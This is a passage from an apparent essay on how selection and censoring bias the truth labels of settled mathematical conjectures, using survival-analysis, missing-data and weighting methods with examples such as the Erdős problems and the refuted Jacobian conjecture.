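The mistake can also distort comparisons between groups. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, analysed 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without a relapse. When deaths were counted as censoring, patients over 30 seemed slightly more likely to be cured than younger ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. The clear difference was that older patients died much more often before relapsing. Similarly, a field with few proofs might seem to have unusually hard conjectures when in fact many of them were false and have already been refuted.

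### How age changes the probability of truth

The probability that an open conjecture is true follows from counting. Of N conjectures posed t years ago, NπS₁(t) are true and still open, and N(1 − π)S₀(t) are false and still open. Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives

P(true | open at age t) = πS₁(t) / [πS₁(t) + (1 − π)S₀(t)].

This is P(Y=1 | X, R=0) for the case where X contains only the conjecture's age.

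In the example, 425 true conjectures (700 × e^(−0.5)) and 67 false ones (300 × e^(−1.5)) are still open after 50 years, so 86% of the open conjectures are true. Of the 508 settled conjectures, 275 (54%) are true. The table compares this case with two others, one with the hazards swapped and one with equal hazards.

| Proof hazard | Refutation hazard | True among settled | True among open |
|---|---|---|---|
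| 0.01 | 0.03 | 54% | 86% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 82% | 46% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 70% | 70% |

A predictor that learned only the average truth rate of settled conjectures would underestimate the rate for open ones by 32 percentage points in the first case and overestimate it by 36 points in the second. In every row, 70% of the initial conjectures are true, and only the speed of proof relative to refutation differs.

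The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that a conjecture still open at age t is true are the original odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by S₁(t)/S₀(t). If the hazards are constant, this ratio is e^((refutation hazard − proof hazard) × t). In the first case, the odds start at 7 to 3 and double every 35 years, so the probability that the conjecture is true is 86% at age 50 and about 95% at age 100.

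The share of true conjectures in the settled group also changes over time. In this example, only 44% of the first few conjectures settled are true, because refutations come quickly. The share among all settled conjectures rises to 54% after 50 years and 61% after 100, and would reach 70% once everything was settled. Longer follow-up therefore makes the settled conjectures more representative of the original thousand and the open ones less so.

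The formula requires π, S₁ and S₀, but the record of settled cases does not determine all three without further assumptions. A conjecture's logical form can help because it affects how the conjecture could be refuted.

### Logical form and refutability

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. *Godel Diffeomorphisms* (2020) gives it as an example of a large class of statements, called Π⁰₁, which say that every whole number has a property that a finite calculation can check. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a computer could confirm this by trying all the smaller primes. That calculation would refute the conjecture using only basic axioms of arithmetic.

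If Goldbach's conjecture is independent of the axioms, it is true. If it were false, a counterexample would exist and give a refutation from the axioms, so the conjecture would not be independent. The same argument works for every statement of this form, including the Riemann hypothesis, which has an equivalent statement of this form.

The argument is reversed for claims that something exists. If an equation has a solution in whole numbers, writing down the solution proves that it does, so if the claim that a solution exists is independent, the equation has no solution.

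The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. If it is false, there is a largest pair, but a computer that reached that pair could not recognise it as the largest, because another might lie further on. *On the Riemann Hypothesis and Hilbert's Tenth Problem* (2023), following Davis, Matiyasevich and Robinson, uses the conjecture as an example of an open problem that nobody has put into Goldbach's form. A stronger version, which limits how far one has to look for the next pair, does have that form.

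| Form of the claim | Example | What a finite check could establish | Truth value if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number passes a finite check | Goldbach's conjecture | That it is false | True |
| Some number passes a finite check | An equation has a whole-number solution | That it is true | False |
| For every number there is another that passes | Twin prime conjecture | Neither | Could be either |

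A finite check could settle only a small minority of the conjectures in the Erdős database. Of the 645 problems without a resolution in October 2026, Willems counts 25 as falsifiable (a finite computation could disprove them if they are false), 7 as verifiable and 8 as decidable. Another 593 have the status of simply "open", which Bloom's website describes as meaning that a finite computation cannot resolve the problem.

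### Long searches without a counterexample

People often argue that a conjecture is probably true because long searches have found no counterexample. The strength of this argument depends on the share of false conjectures that the search would have caught. In the formula for truth given age, S₁ is 1 because a search for counterexamples never refutes a true conjecture, and S₀ is q, the share of false conjectures whose first counterexample lies beyond the range of the search. If 70% of conjectures are true before the search, finding no counterexample raises the probability of truth to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3q). That is 96% if the search would have caught nine out of ten false conjectures (q = 0.1), but only 72% if it would have caught one in ten (q = 0.9).

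No finite search could find a counterexample to the twin prime conjecture, so q is 1 and the absence of a counterexample is no evidence. Computers keep finding larger twin primes, but that is a different kind of evidence.

Even for claims of Goldbach's form, q can be large. *OEIS Open* lists conjectures about integer sequences that language models settled in 2026, and several were refuted by large counterexamples. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2013 that a certain quantity stays below 2(pₙ − 1), where pₙ is the nth prime, but the bound fails at n = 550,172. Three other conjectures, from 2015, 2016 and 2020, fail at 51,156, 69,383 and 236,791. If those are the smallest counterexamples, a search through the first 50,000 cases would have missed all four. The list consists of the cases that took the models the most resources to settle, so typical counterexamples are probably smaller.

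The argument from failed searches also leaves out failed attempts at a proof. Suppose a search would by now have refuted 90% of the false conjectures of some kind, and mathematicians would have proved 90% of the true ones. S₁ and S₀ are then both 0.1, and a conjecture that is still open has the same 70% probability of being true as when someone posed it. A long failed search is strong evidence for a conjecture if a false one would probably have been refuted by now and a true one would probably still lack a proof. The second condition is doubtful for a conjecture that many people have tried hard to prove.

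### Conjectures that never settle

Independent statements complicate the mixture because some conjectures may stay open forever. A statement is independent of a particular set of axioms if those axioms can neither prove nor refute it. The Paris–Harrington statement, a variant of Ramsey's theorem about order in large structures, is independent of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It still has a truth label because it can be proved in ZFC, the stronger axioms of set theory. Statements that ZFC cannot decide either are the difficult cases for a training set.

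Willems counts three Erdős problems that are independent of ZFC, three that are not provable in it and six that are not disprovable in it, which together make up 1% of the database. None of the six can have Goldbach's form, because a proof that ZFC cannot disprove such a statement would also prove the statement true. Huschenbeth noted that the website colours all three categories green, the colour for solved problems. A data set labelled by colour would therefore contain settled conjectures with no truth value.

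Nobody knows how many of the other open problems are independent. Logicians can build independent statements of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, but these have mostly been about proofs and consistency, and logicians have sought a more natural example for decades. Golshani (2026), in *A true $\Pi^0_1$ sentence independence of PA*, gives one about tilings, the statement that for every n, copies of two particular shapes can cover a patch of size n in a certain grid without overlapping. If this were false, a computer could find a patch with no covering by trying every arrangement. The shapes encode a computation whose outcome ZFC cannot decide, so the example is little evidence that the conjectures people normally pose are independent.

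Medical statisticians use cure models when some patients will never have the event. If a share c of conjectures never settles and the others have survival function S_u(t), then the survival function for all conjectures is S(t) = c + (1 − c)S_u(t). This curve falls and then levels off at c. An estimate of c read from the height of the flat part can be wrong because, as Yuen and Musta (2026) point out in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, censoring makes a cured patient indistinguishable from one whose event has not happened yet.

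Suppose that 90% of conjectures have a hazard of 0.02 a year and the remaining 10% are never settled. After 100 years, 22.2% are still open. If the remaining 10% instead have a hazard of 0.001 a year, 21.2% are still open. With 1,000 conjectures, chance typically moves the observed share by about 1.3 points, so the two cases could not be reliably distinguished from a century of data. They could be distinguished after 1,000 years, when 10% would still be open if the remaining conjectures are never settled, compared with under 4% if their hazard is 0.001.

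More data over the same period would not remove the problem. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 patients, none of whom was cured. The patients' hazard rose and fell in waves, so their survival curve had flat stretches but eventually dropped to zero. With follow-up of two to three time units, the curve seemed to level off at around 55%, and standard tests indicated both that there was a plateau and that the follow-up was long enough to trust it. With follow-up of six to seven units, the curve seemed to level off at about 25%, and the tests again supported both conclusions.

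Yuen and Musta propose a more relaxed standard, under which follow-up is sufficient if fewer than, say, 1% of the patients who are not cured would have the event after the study ends. Their test requires the analyst to name a time after which the event is almost impossible, and it assumes that the density of event times does not rise in the tail. Neither condition can safely be assumed for conjectures. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 years at the end of 2025, and it was settled the following year along with hundreds of other problems.

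The estimated probability that a very old open conjecture is true can depend heavily on how many conjectures will never be settled, which cannot be determined from the data. In the example with a proof hazard of 0.03 and a refutation hazard of 0.01, about 2 of the 700 true conjectures and 41 of the 300 false ones are still open after 200 years, so an open conjecture has a 4% chance of being true. If 50 of the 700 true conjectures are independent, about 52 true ones are still open alongside the same 41 false ones, and the probability rises to 56%. With the original hazards, the same change has almost no effect because nearly all the conjectures still open after 200 years are already true.

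### Checks that register only one outcome

Some collections of open problems can record only one of the two outcomes. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of about 50 problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, a computer program checks each proposed solution. Most problems ask for an object, such as a Hadamard matrix of order 668, and the program can confirm that an object has the required properties but cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that the programs could accept, because the object does not exist or is too large to check.

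In the formula for truth given age, "true" now means that an acceptable solution exists, and S₀ stays at 1 forever because a problem without a solution can never be labeled "false". Suppose 75% of the problems have solutions. Once people and machines have solved half of those, every label in the data is "true", but only 60% of the open problems have solutions. Once they have solved 90%, the share among the open problems is 23%. A truth predictor trained on these labels would predict that every requested object exists, and its predictions about the open problems would become less accurate with each new success.

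If the object is a counterexample, the labels are one-sided in the other direction, because the program can register that a conjecture is false but not that it is true. One problem in the collection amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Epoch AI left out similar problems where mathematicians expect no counterexample to exist. Its original announcement, *FrontierMath*, gives Goldbach's conjecture as an example and explains that failing to find a counterexample to a true conjecture would provide no information about an AI system.

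Mathematicians can prove by ordinary means that an object does not exist. Epoch AI then marks the problem as solved if AI did most of the work, and removes it if people did. Removal turns a known negative answer into a censored case, which is the same mistake as counting refutations as censored proofs. In September 2026, Epoch also removed a problem requiring a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that one small enough to check existed. That censoring is informative, since Epoch removed the problem because its prospects had worsened.

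Collections that accept formal proofs avoid most of this. In *OEIS Open* and *FrontierMath Erdős*, a model can submit a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so true and false conjectures can both receive labels, though an independent conjecture never would. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, all of which were open in August.

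## How the choice of problems selects the labels

Before a conjecture gets a truth label, someone has to propose it, someone usually puts it on a list, and someone has to look for a proof or a counterexample and find one. True and false conjectures may pass each of these stages at different rates, which would change the share of true statements that a truth predictor learns from.

### From statement to label

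Mathematicians usually test a statement on examples before they conjecture it, so false statements with small counterexamples seldom become conjectures. This screening raises the share of true statements among both settled and open conjectures, and it weakens some later evidence. For example, if the proposer had already checked the first thousand cases, checking them again gives no new evidence about whether the conjecture is true.

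Thomas Bloom started his website of Erdős problems for his own use in early 2023 with a couple of hundred entries, and it had nearly 1,000 by August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine. Where Erdős had been ambiguous, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question, and that choice can decide whether the answer is yes or no. The list also affected which problems people attempted. Erdős's questions had been scattered across more than 1,000 papers, and AI companies took an interest once they could find them in one place.

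In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' comments on an AI result, Daniel Litt contrasts mathematicians, who pick a few questions out of curiosity, with the best autonomous AI work, which has come from going through entire problem lists. So few people work in Litt's area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, that arguably every problem there gets too little attention.

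Even when a team attempts every problem on a list, the choice of list still affects which problems get labels. A Google DeepMind team ran its agent on the 353 Erdős problems that contributors to an open-source library had already written in Lean. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 open problems for their difficulty and interest. Seven of them concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), a favourite topic of his.

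The success of an attempt can depend on details that no data set records. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who solved several Erdős problems with GPT-5.2, told Quanta Magazine that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to word their prompts so that the problem seemed easier than it was.

Failed attempts usually go unrecorded as well. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Tao's remark that "Successes are announced and failures are not." R = 0 therefore covers both conjectures that nobody has seriously tried to settle and those that people have tried and failed to settle. The neglected ones probably resemble the settled cases more. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. On Bloom's 68 harder problems, with a budget of $300 each, the best of five AI models solved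 3% and the others solved none.

### Belief and the direction of effort

People who believe a conjecture tend to look for a proof, which they can't find if the conjecture is false. They may still come across a counterexample, but probably less often than people looking for one. Two famous refutations from 2026 give some idea of how much this matters.

In 1946 Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. A square grid gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. In one explicit version of the argument, that amount is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is too small for any computer experiment to have revealed.

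According to OpenAI, the prevailing belief before this result was that square grids were nearly optimal. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison attributes this belief partly to a 2025 proof of a matching bound for typical ways of measuring distance. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Bloom infers that most human effort probably went into proving the conjecture. Timothy Gowers writes that he had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. By contrast, Arul Shankar, who read the OpenAI model's recorded reasoning, reports that the model spent a significant majority of its thoughts trying to construct a counterexample.

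Gowers also suggests a way to measure how much difficulty such a belief adds. He estimates the difficulty of a proof as roughly 2^k + t, where k is the number of bits of hints an expert would need and t is the time to reconstruct the proof from them. "Look for a counterexample" would normally be a one-bit hint, but he counts it as more because it was so surprising. For someone who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint would be worth log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, making this step ten times as difficult as at even odds.

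Belief in the conjecture was only one obstacle to refuting it. Erdős offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof, but a disproof was hard to find. Will Sawin points out that the most natural generalisation of the grid, which uses points from another fixed number system, gives exactly the bound Erdős already had. A mathematician who seriously tried to refute the conjecture could easily have given up there. The successful construction used a sequence of ever larger number systems, and Bloom notes that finding it also required familiarity with class field theory, a branch of algebra far from geometry.

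The Jacobian conjecture had much less consensus behind it. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, then a determinant formed from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. The conjecture was that the converse also holds. Keller asked the question in 1939 for two variables and integer coefficients, although *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over $\mathbb{C}^n$ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) traces the exact statement to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus. Levent Alpöge and Claude refuted the conjecture for three variables in July 2026, and Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, gave further counterexamples in three, four and five variables.

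*Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture*, a survey van den Essen wrote in the 1990s, recounts many attempts to prove the conjecture, including several false proofs that journals published. It also gives reasons to think the conjecture is false. Van den Essen saw strong evidence that a closely related problem has a negative answer when there are enough variables. Researchers in the area were used to looking for counterexamples, and he had himself refuted a related conjecture by Gary Meisters. A 2015 book quoted in Harvard's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* describes the conjecture as widely believed for two variables but suspected to be false for more.

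Experts doubted the Jacobian Conjecture for decades but could not refute it. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, September 2026) shows that elementary algebra and a series of simple choices are enough to find a counterexample. Van den Essen had worked on the problem since 1985, but he found this route only after a former student pointed out a telling feature of Alpöge's example.

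Belief probably delayed the refutation of the unit distance conjecture, but it explains much less about the Jacobian conjecture. Nobody recorded how many hours mathematicians spent trying to prove or refute either one, and both are famous partly because their refutations were surprising. Other anecdotes have the same weaknesses. In *Guessing the Truth* (2010), Lipton collects cases in which most experts guessed wrong, and he admits that he once worked hard on the wrong side of a question. Igor Pak, who helped refute the bunkbed conjecture about random networks in 2024, had doubted it from the beginning and has criticised mathematicians for concentrating on proofs, according to Quanta Magazine (2024).

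### How labels come to be missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of being missing depends on. The classification goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which shows when an analyst may ignore the process that removed the data. For conjectures, the relevant quantity is P(R=1 | X, Y), the probability that a conjecture with features X and truth value Y has been settled.

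In the simplest case, every conjecture's label is equally likely to be missing. If someone hid a random half of the 22 million answers from the Equational Theories Project, the visible half would be a fair sample of the whole. The textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* calls such data missing completely at random.

Labels are what Rubin called "missing at random" if the probability that a conjecture has been settled depends on its recorded features X but, once those are fixed, not on its truth Y: P(R=1 | X, Y) = P(R=1 | X). The name is easy to confuse with the first case. Suppose mathematicians have settled 60% of the conjectures in graph theory and 10% of those in algebraic geometry, and that within each field they have settled true and false conjectures at the same rate. A predictor that learns a separate probability for each field will then be right on average about the open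 conjectures in both.

The hardest case is when the probability that a conjecture gets a label depends on something unseen. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. The unseen factor could be the truth value itself, as when a computer search for counterexamples labels only false conjectures. It could also be an unrecorded property associated with truth, such as tractability, which is how likely a conjecture is to be settled if people or machines work on it.

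Machine learning researchers call a version of this difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases them, so past judges' decisions determined which outcomes are in the data. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem with small loans. Lenders see repayments only from the applicants they approved, and loan officers may have based approvals on impressions they never wrote down.

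Mathematicians similarly influence which conjectures get truth labels. Of two conjectures with the same recorded features, a specialist may take up the one that resembles a problem she has just solved, and no database contains that reason. Unlike releasing a defendant, which always produces an outcome, working on a conjecture produces a label only if the work succeeds, and success can depend on whether the conjecture is true.

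### The odds identity

The effect of selection on the labels follows from Bayes' rule. Let s₁ be P(R=1 | true, X), the share of true conjectures with features X that have been settled, and let s₀ be P(R=1 | false, X), the same share for false ones. Then

P(true | settled, X) = s₁ × P(true | X) / P(R=1 | X)

P(false | settled, X) = s₀ × P(false | X) / P(R=1 | X).

Dividing the first line by the second removes the common denominator and gives

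odds of truth among settled cases = odds in the whole population × s₁/s₀.

The same steps with R = 0 give

odds of truth among open cases = odds in the whole population × (1 − s₁)/(1 − s₀).

The last line gives the formula for how age changes the odds of truth when 1 − s₁ and 1 − s₀ are the survival functions S₁(t) and S₀(t). If both the settled and the open conjectures include some true and some false ones, the two groups have the same odds of truth only if s₁ = s₀.

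When mathematicians have settled few conjectures, selection distorts the share of true conjectures much more among the settled ones than among the open ones. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 conjectures are true, and that mathematicians have settled 2% of the true ones and 6% of the false ones. Then 33% of the settled conjectures are true, compared with 61% of the open ones and 60% of all 1,000.

The identity also shows how belief can affect the record. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 conjectures are true, but mathematicians cannot tell which. They try to prove 900 and refute the other 100, and they succeed in 30% of the cases where they chose the right direction. They then prove 27% of the true conjectures and refute 3% of the false ones. The settled group is 95% true and the open group only 64%. Someone who looked only at the settled cases would think that the mathematicians' confidence was justified.

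This example exaggerates the effect if failed proofs often lead to counterexamples. Suppose they do for 15% of the false conjectures that mathematicians try to prove. Mathematicians then refute 16.5% of false conjectures overall, and the shares become 79% among settled conjectures and 67% among open ones.

In the Erdős database, 71% of the true-or-false labels are "true", or odds of about 2.4 to 1. Assuming again that all 645 open problems are yes-or-no questions with a truth value, about 55% of them are true if true problems have been 1.5 times as likely to be settled as false ones. But the labels alone are equally consistent with false problems having been 1.5 times as likely to be settled, in which case the figure is about 84%.

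### When tractability is not recorded

Selection can cause bias even if truth has no direct effect on which conjectures get settled. Suppose 1,000 conjectures have identical recorded features. Of these, 600 are tractable, and half of those are true. The other 400 are intractable, and 90% of those are true. Mathematicians have settled 80% of the tractable conjectures and 10% of the intractable ones, whatever their truth value.

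| | All | Settled | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable | 600 (300 true) | 480 (240 true) | 120 (60 true) |
| Intractable | 400 (360 true) | 40 (36 true) | 360 (324 true) |
| Total | 1,000 (660 true) | 520 (276 true) | 480 (384 true) |
| Share true | 66% | 53% | 80% |

Within each row, true and false conjectures have the same chance of being settled. Over the whole population, mathematicians have settled 42% of the true conjectures (276 of 660) and 72% of the false ones (244 of 340), because false conjectures are more often tractable. The odds identity uses only these two rates and gives the same 53% and 80% as the table.

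A predictor without access to tractability can't tell these conjectures apart, so it gives each one a probability of 0.53. If its builder tests it on 100 held-out settled conjectures, about 53 will be true and the predictor will look calibrated. On the open conjectures, its probability is 27 percentage points too low. More labels from the same process would make the 0.53 more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

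The error could just as easily be in the other direction. If only 10% of the intractable conjectures were true, 47% of the settled cases would be true, but 20% of the open ones would be.

If the data set recorded tractability, labels would be missing at random given X. The predictor would learn probabilities of 0.5 for tractable conjectures and 0.9 for intractable ones, which average 0.80 over the open cases. Corrections that reweight the settled cases rely on the same principle. But the 0.9 would be estimated from only 40 settled conjectures, so chance could easily move it by five percentage points. If mathematicians had settled no intractable conjectures, the predictor could not learn the 0.9 from the data at all. These corrections therefore require overlap, which means that every kind of open conjecture has some chance of appearing among the settled ones.

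### Whether the full text removes the bias

The argument that a truth predictor will be biased on open conjectures can be set out in four steps:

1. The predictor gets truth labels only from settled conjectures.
2. It assigns similar probabilities to conjectures that look alike to it.
3. Among conjectures that look alike to it, true and false ones are settled at different rates.
4. By the odds identity, the share of true statements then differs between settled and open conjectures that look alike, so probabilities that fit the settled ones are wrong for the open ones.

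The first step holds by construction, and the last follows by arithmetic. The errors could still cancel on average if the predictor's estimates were too high for some kinds of conjecture and too low for others, but it would then be miscalibrated on each kind. The serious objection is to the third step.

If X is the full text of a conjecture, it determines the truth value Y, whereas defendants with identical files can behave differently after release. Once X is fixed, the chance of being settled therefore can't depend on Y, so labels are missing at random given X, however mathematicians choose their problems. In the odds identity, the population odds for any one text are either zero or infinite, so multiplying them by s₁/s₀ changes nothing. On this view, there is no hidden selection for a learner whose input is the whole statement.

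That is correct, but only a learner with unlimited computing power could fully exploit it, and such a learner could search for proofs directly and would hardly need the labels. A practical predictor must rely on coarser cues, such as a statement's field, its logical form and its similarity to settled statements. Many true statements share these cues with false ones. The odds identity applies to such statements with the cues in place of X, so tractability can again cause a bias that the predictor cannot detect.

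The Jacobian conjecture shows how far apart the text and its truth value can be. The counterexample fits on a few lines. With u = 1 − 2xy/3, van den Essen's version sends the point (x, y, z) to

(u³z − (2/9)y²u(3u + 1), xu²z + (1/9)y(9u² − 6u − 2), x + x²y + x³z).

The map has determinant −1/9 everywhere, but it sends both (1, 0, −1) and (0, −9, 71) to (−1, −1, 0), so it has no inverse. The wording of the conjecture had always implied that such a map exists, yet experts who knew it by heart took 87 years to find one.

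The two-variable case is still open, according to *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026). Its statement differs from the three-variable one only in the number of variables. A predictor based on resemblance would probably label it false, since the conjecture fails for every larger number of variables, but the experts in the 2015 book believed it was true.

Open statements may also lie outside the range of the training data. Two rules for predicting truth can agree on every settled conjecture and disagree on the open ones, and the labels can't show which is right. If X is the full text, there is no overlap, because each text is either settled or open. Any prediction about an open conjecture is therefore an extrapolation, and it is least reliable if the conjecture is open because settling it requires ideas that no settled case required.

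Selective labels raise the same concern in other fields. The 2018 paper *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for selection often fail on such data, even when everything relevant is recorded. Tao's program for equational laws is a small mathematical example. It does worse on hard implications than on random ones, even though it has the complete laws.

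The objection gives a reason to expect the bias to shrink as predictors improve, since a model that extracts more information from the text will confuse fewer true statements with false ones. A model that can also write proofs could settle some open conjectures. Those would join the training set, and the conjectures still open would be the hardest for the model to judge.

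## Corrections that use recorded features

Selection bias is easiest to correct when labels are missing at random, meaning that true and false conjectures with the same recorded features are equally likely to be settled. The settled conjectures with any given features are then a fair sample of all conjectures with those features. Only the proportions of conjectures with different features are wrong, and weighting can correct them.

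### Weighting by the chance of being settled

Inverse probability weighting uses e(X), the probability that a conjecture with features X has been settled. Out of n such conjectures, about n × e(X) are settled, so giving each of these a weight of 1/e(X) makes them represent all n. To represent only the open ones, which number about n × (1 − e(X)), each settled conjecture needs a weight of (1 − e(X))/e(X).

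The earlier example has 600 tractable and 400 intractable conjectures, but now the data set records which group each one belongs to. Mathematicians have settled 80% of the tractable conjectures and 10% of the intractable ones.

| | Settled | True among settled | Weight to represent all 1,000 | Weight to represent the open ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable | 480 | 240 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 |
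| Intractable | 40 | 36 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 |

The first set of weights gives true conjectures a total weight of 240 × 1.25 + 36 × 10 = 660 out of 1,000, or 66%. The second set gives them 240 × 0.25 + 36 × 9 = 384 out of 480, or 80%. Both figures match the real shares, whereas the unweighted share is 53%.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. For the open conjectures it is 480²/(480 × 0.25² + 40 × 9²), or about 70. This is far below the 520 labels because 40 of them carry three quarters of the weight. An estimate from 70 random cases is typically off by about five percentage points, compared with about two for 520.

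The correction also needs accurate values of e(X). If an analyst thought mathematicians had settled 20% of the intractable conjectures when the true figure was 10%, the weight on those conjectures would drop from 9 to 4, and the estimate for the open cases would drop from 80% to 73%.

### Kinds of conjecture that nobody has settled

Weighting fails if e(X) is zero for some kind of open conjecture, because no settled case represents it. Suppose the population also contains 200 open conjectures of a third kind, and no conjecture of that kind has ever been settled. The weighted estimate is still 80%, but the real share among the 680 open conjectures could be anything from 56% (if none of the 200 are true) to 86% (if all of them are). A kind whose conjectures have all been settled causes no problem, because none are left to predict.

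A statistical model can hide this failure. Logistic regression, for example, returns a positive probability for any combination of features, even one with no settled cases. Analysts often set a minimum for these probabilities to avoid very large weights. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) uses a minimum of 0.02, which limits each weight to 50, but warns that this does not protect against a wrong model.

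Overlap sometimes fails for logical reasons. In *OEIS Open*, a language model proved that a pattern Zhi-Wei Sun proposed in 2012 for sums of primes would imply Goldbach's conjecture. While Goldbach's conjecture is open, nobody can have proved a statement known to imply it, though someone may have refuted one. Every label for such statements is therefore "false", and no weighting can raise the estimated share of true ones above zero. The labels are also not missing at random, because only false statements can receive one.

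Recording more features makes it more plausible that they explain which conjectures get settled, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied this conflict for medical and social data using strict overlap, which requires every probability to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. As the number of features grows, strict overlap forces the two groups to have more and more similar features on average. The underlying problem, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, is that group membership becomes more predictable with each added feature. In the extreme case, where X is the full text of a conjecture, e(X) is always 0 or 1.

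An analyst can use trimming, which limits estimates to the open conjectures that resemble some settled ones. Those estimates may be sound, but the conjectures left out probably include many that people most want to know about.

### Weights for censoring

A conjecture may also lack a label because it is young. Suppose the analyst chooses an age τ and asks whether each conjecture was proved by that age. The answer is not yet known for open conjectures younger than τ. James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky developed weights for this kind of problem in 1992, in work on AIDS studies.

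The weights depend on G(t), the probability that a conjecture was posed long enough ago for us to observe it beyond age t. In the version described in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* (Prince, Bommert and colleagues, 2025), a conjecture settled at age T, no later than τ, gets weight 1/G(T). One that was still open at age τ gets 1/G(τ), and an open conjecture that has not reached τ gets zero. The method assumes that the date of posing is unrelated to the resolution time among conjectures with the same features.

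Suppose mathematicians posed 1,000 conjectures 100 years ago and another 1,000 conjectures 30 years ago. In each group 700 are true, with a proof hazard of 0.01 a year, and 300 are false, with a refutation hazard of 0.03 a year. We want the share proved by age 50. Up to age 30 we can observe both groups, so G is 1. After that we can observe only the older group, so G is 1/2. Mathematicians proved about 181 conjectures in each group before age 30, each with weight 1. They proved about another 94 in the older group between ages 30 and 50, each with weight 2. The weighted total is about 551 out of 2,000, or 28%, which is the true share.

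If the analyst had dropped the 641 younger conjectures that are still open, the estimate would have been 34%. *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* cites two medical studies in which treating censored cases as missing data led to poor predictions.

But 28% is far below the 70% of conjectures that are true. A true conjecture that takes 60 years to prove counts as "not proved by age 50", just like a false one. The weights recover P(proved by age τ | X), which is at most P(true | X). Increasing τ to 100 raises the figure to 44%. No weighting can raise it further, because nobody has observed any of these conjectures past age 100. For the OpenConjecture data set, τ has to be less than a year.

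The weights become unreliable well before that limit if few conjectures are old enough. *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes* (2022) notes that they can be unstable when most of the censoring happens before the chosen time. The weights are also wrong if one G is used for every field and conjectures are much younger in some fields than in others. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* recommends estimating G separately for different features then. It also gives a simple recipe for machine learning: estimating G, computing the weights, and training an ordinary classifier with them. That classifier would predict whether mathematicians will prove a conjecture by a certain age, which is useful for planning research but doesn't predict whether the conjecture is true.

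### Modelling truth and timing together

Predicting whether a conjecture is true, and not just whether it will be proved by age τ, requires a model of the proofs that have not happened yet. Larson and Dinse's mixture of true and false conjectures provides one if each of its parts depends on the recorded features. The likelihood has the same form as before, with π(X) replacing π, so an open conjecture of age t contributes π(X)S₁(t) + (1 − π(X))S₀(t).

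This joint likelihood allows true and false conjectures with the same features to be settled at different speeds, which inverse probability weighting does not. But it requires an assumption about the shape of the resolution-time densities, f₁ and f₀, at ages beyond those in the data.

Suppose we follow 1,000 conjectures for 50 years, 700 of them true, with the same constant hazards as before. Proofs arrive at a rate of 7 a year at first, and the rate falls by 1% a year. If we assume it keeps falling that way forever, proofs will total 7/0.01 = 700. Refutations start at 9 a year and fall by 3% a year, so on the same assumption they will total 9/0.03 = 300. The model therefore gets the right value of π, 0.7, although half of the conjectures are still open after 50 years.

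Without an assumption about shape, the same data constrain π much less. After 50 years there are 275 proofs, 233 refutations and 492 open conjectures. Any number of the open ones could be true, so every π from 28% to 77% fits the record equally well.

Assuming the wrong hazard shape can badly distort the estimates. Suppose half of the 700 true conjectures have a proof hazard of 0.05 and half have a hazard of 0.005, while false ones still have a hazard of 0.03. If an analyst fits constant hazards to the expected results after 50 years, the best fit puts the share of true conjectures at 47% and the chance that an open one is true at 19%, when the real chance is 82%. Proofs quickly become rarer as the easier conjectures run out. Under a constant hazard, that decline implies that few true conjectures are left, so the fit treats most of the open ones as false.

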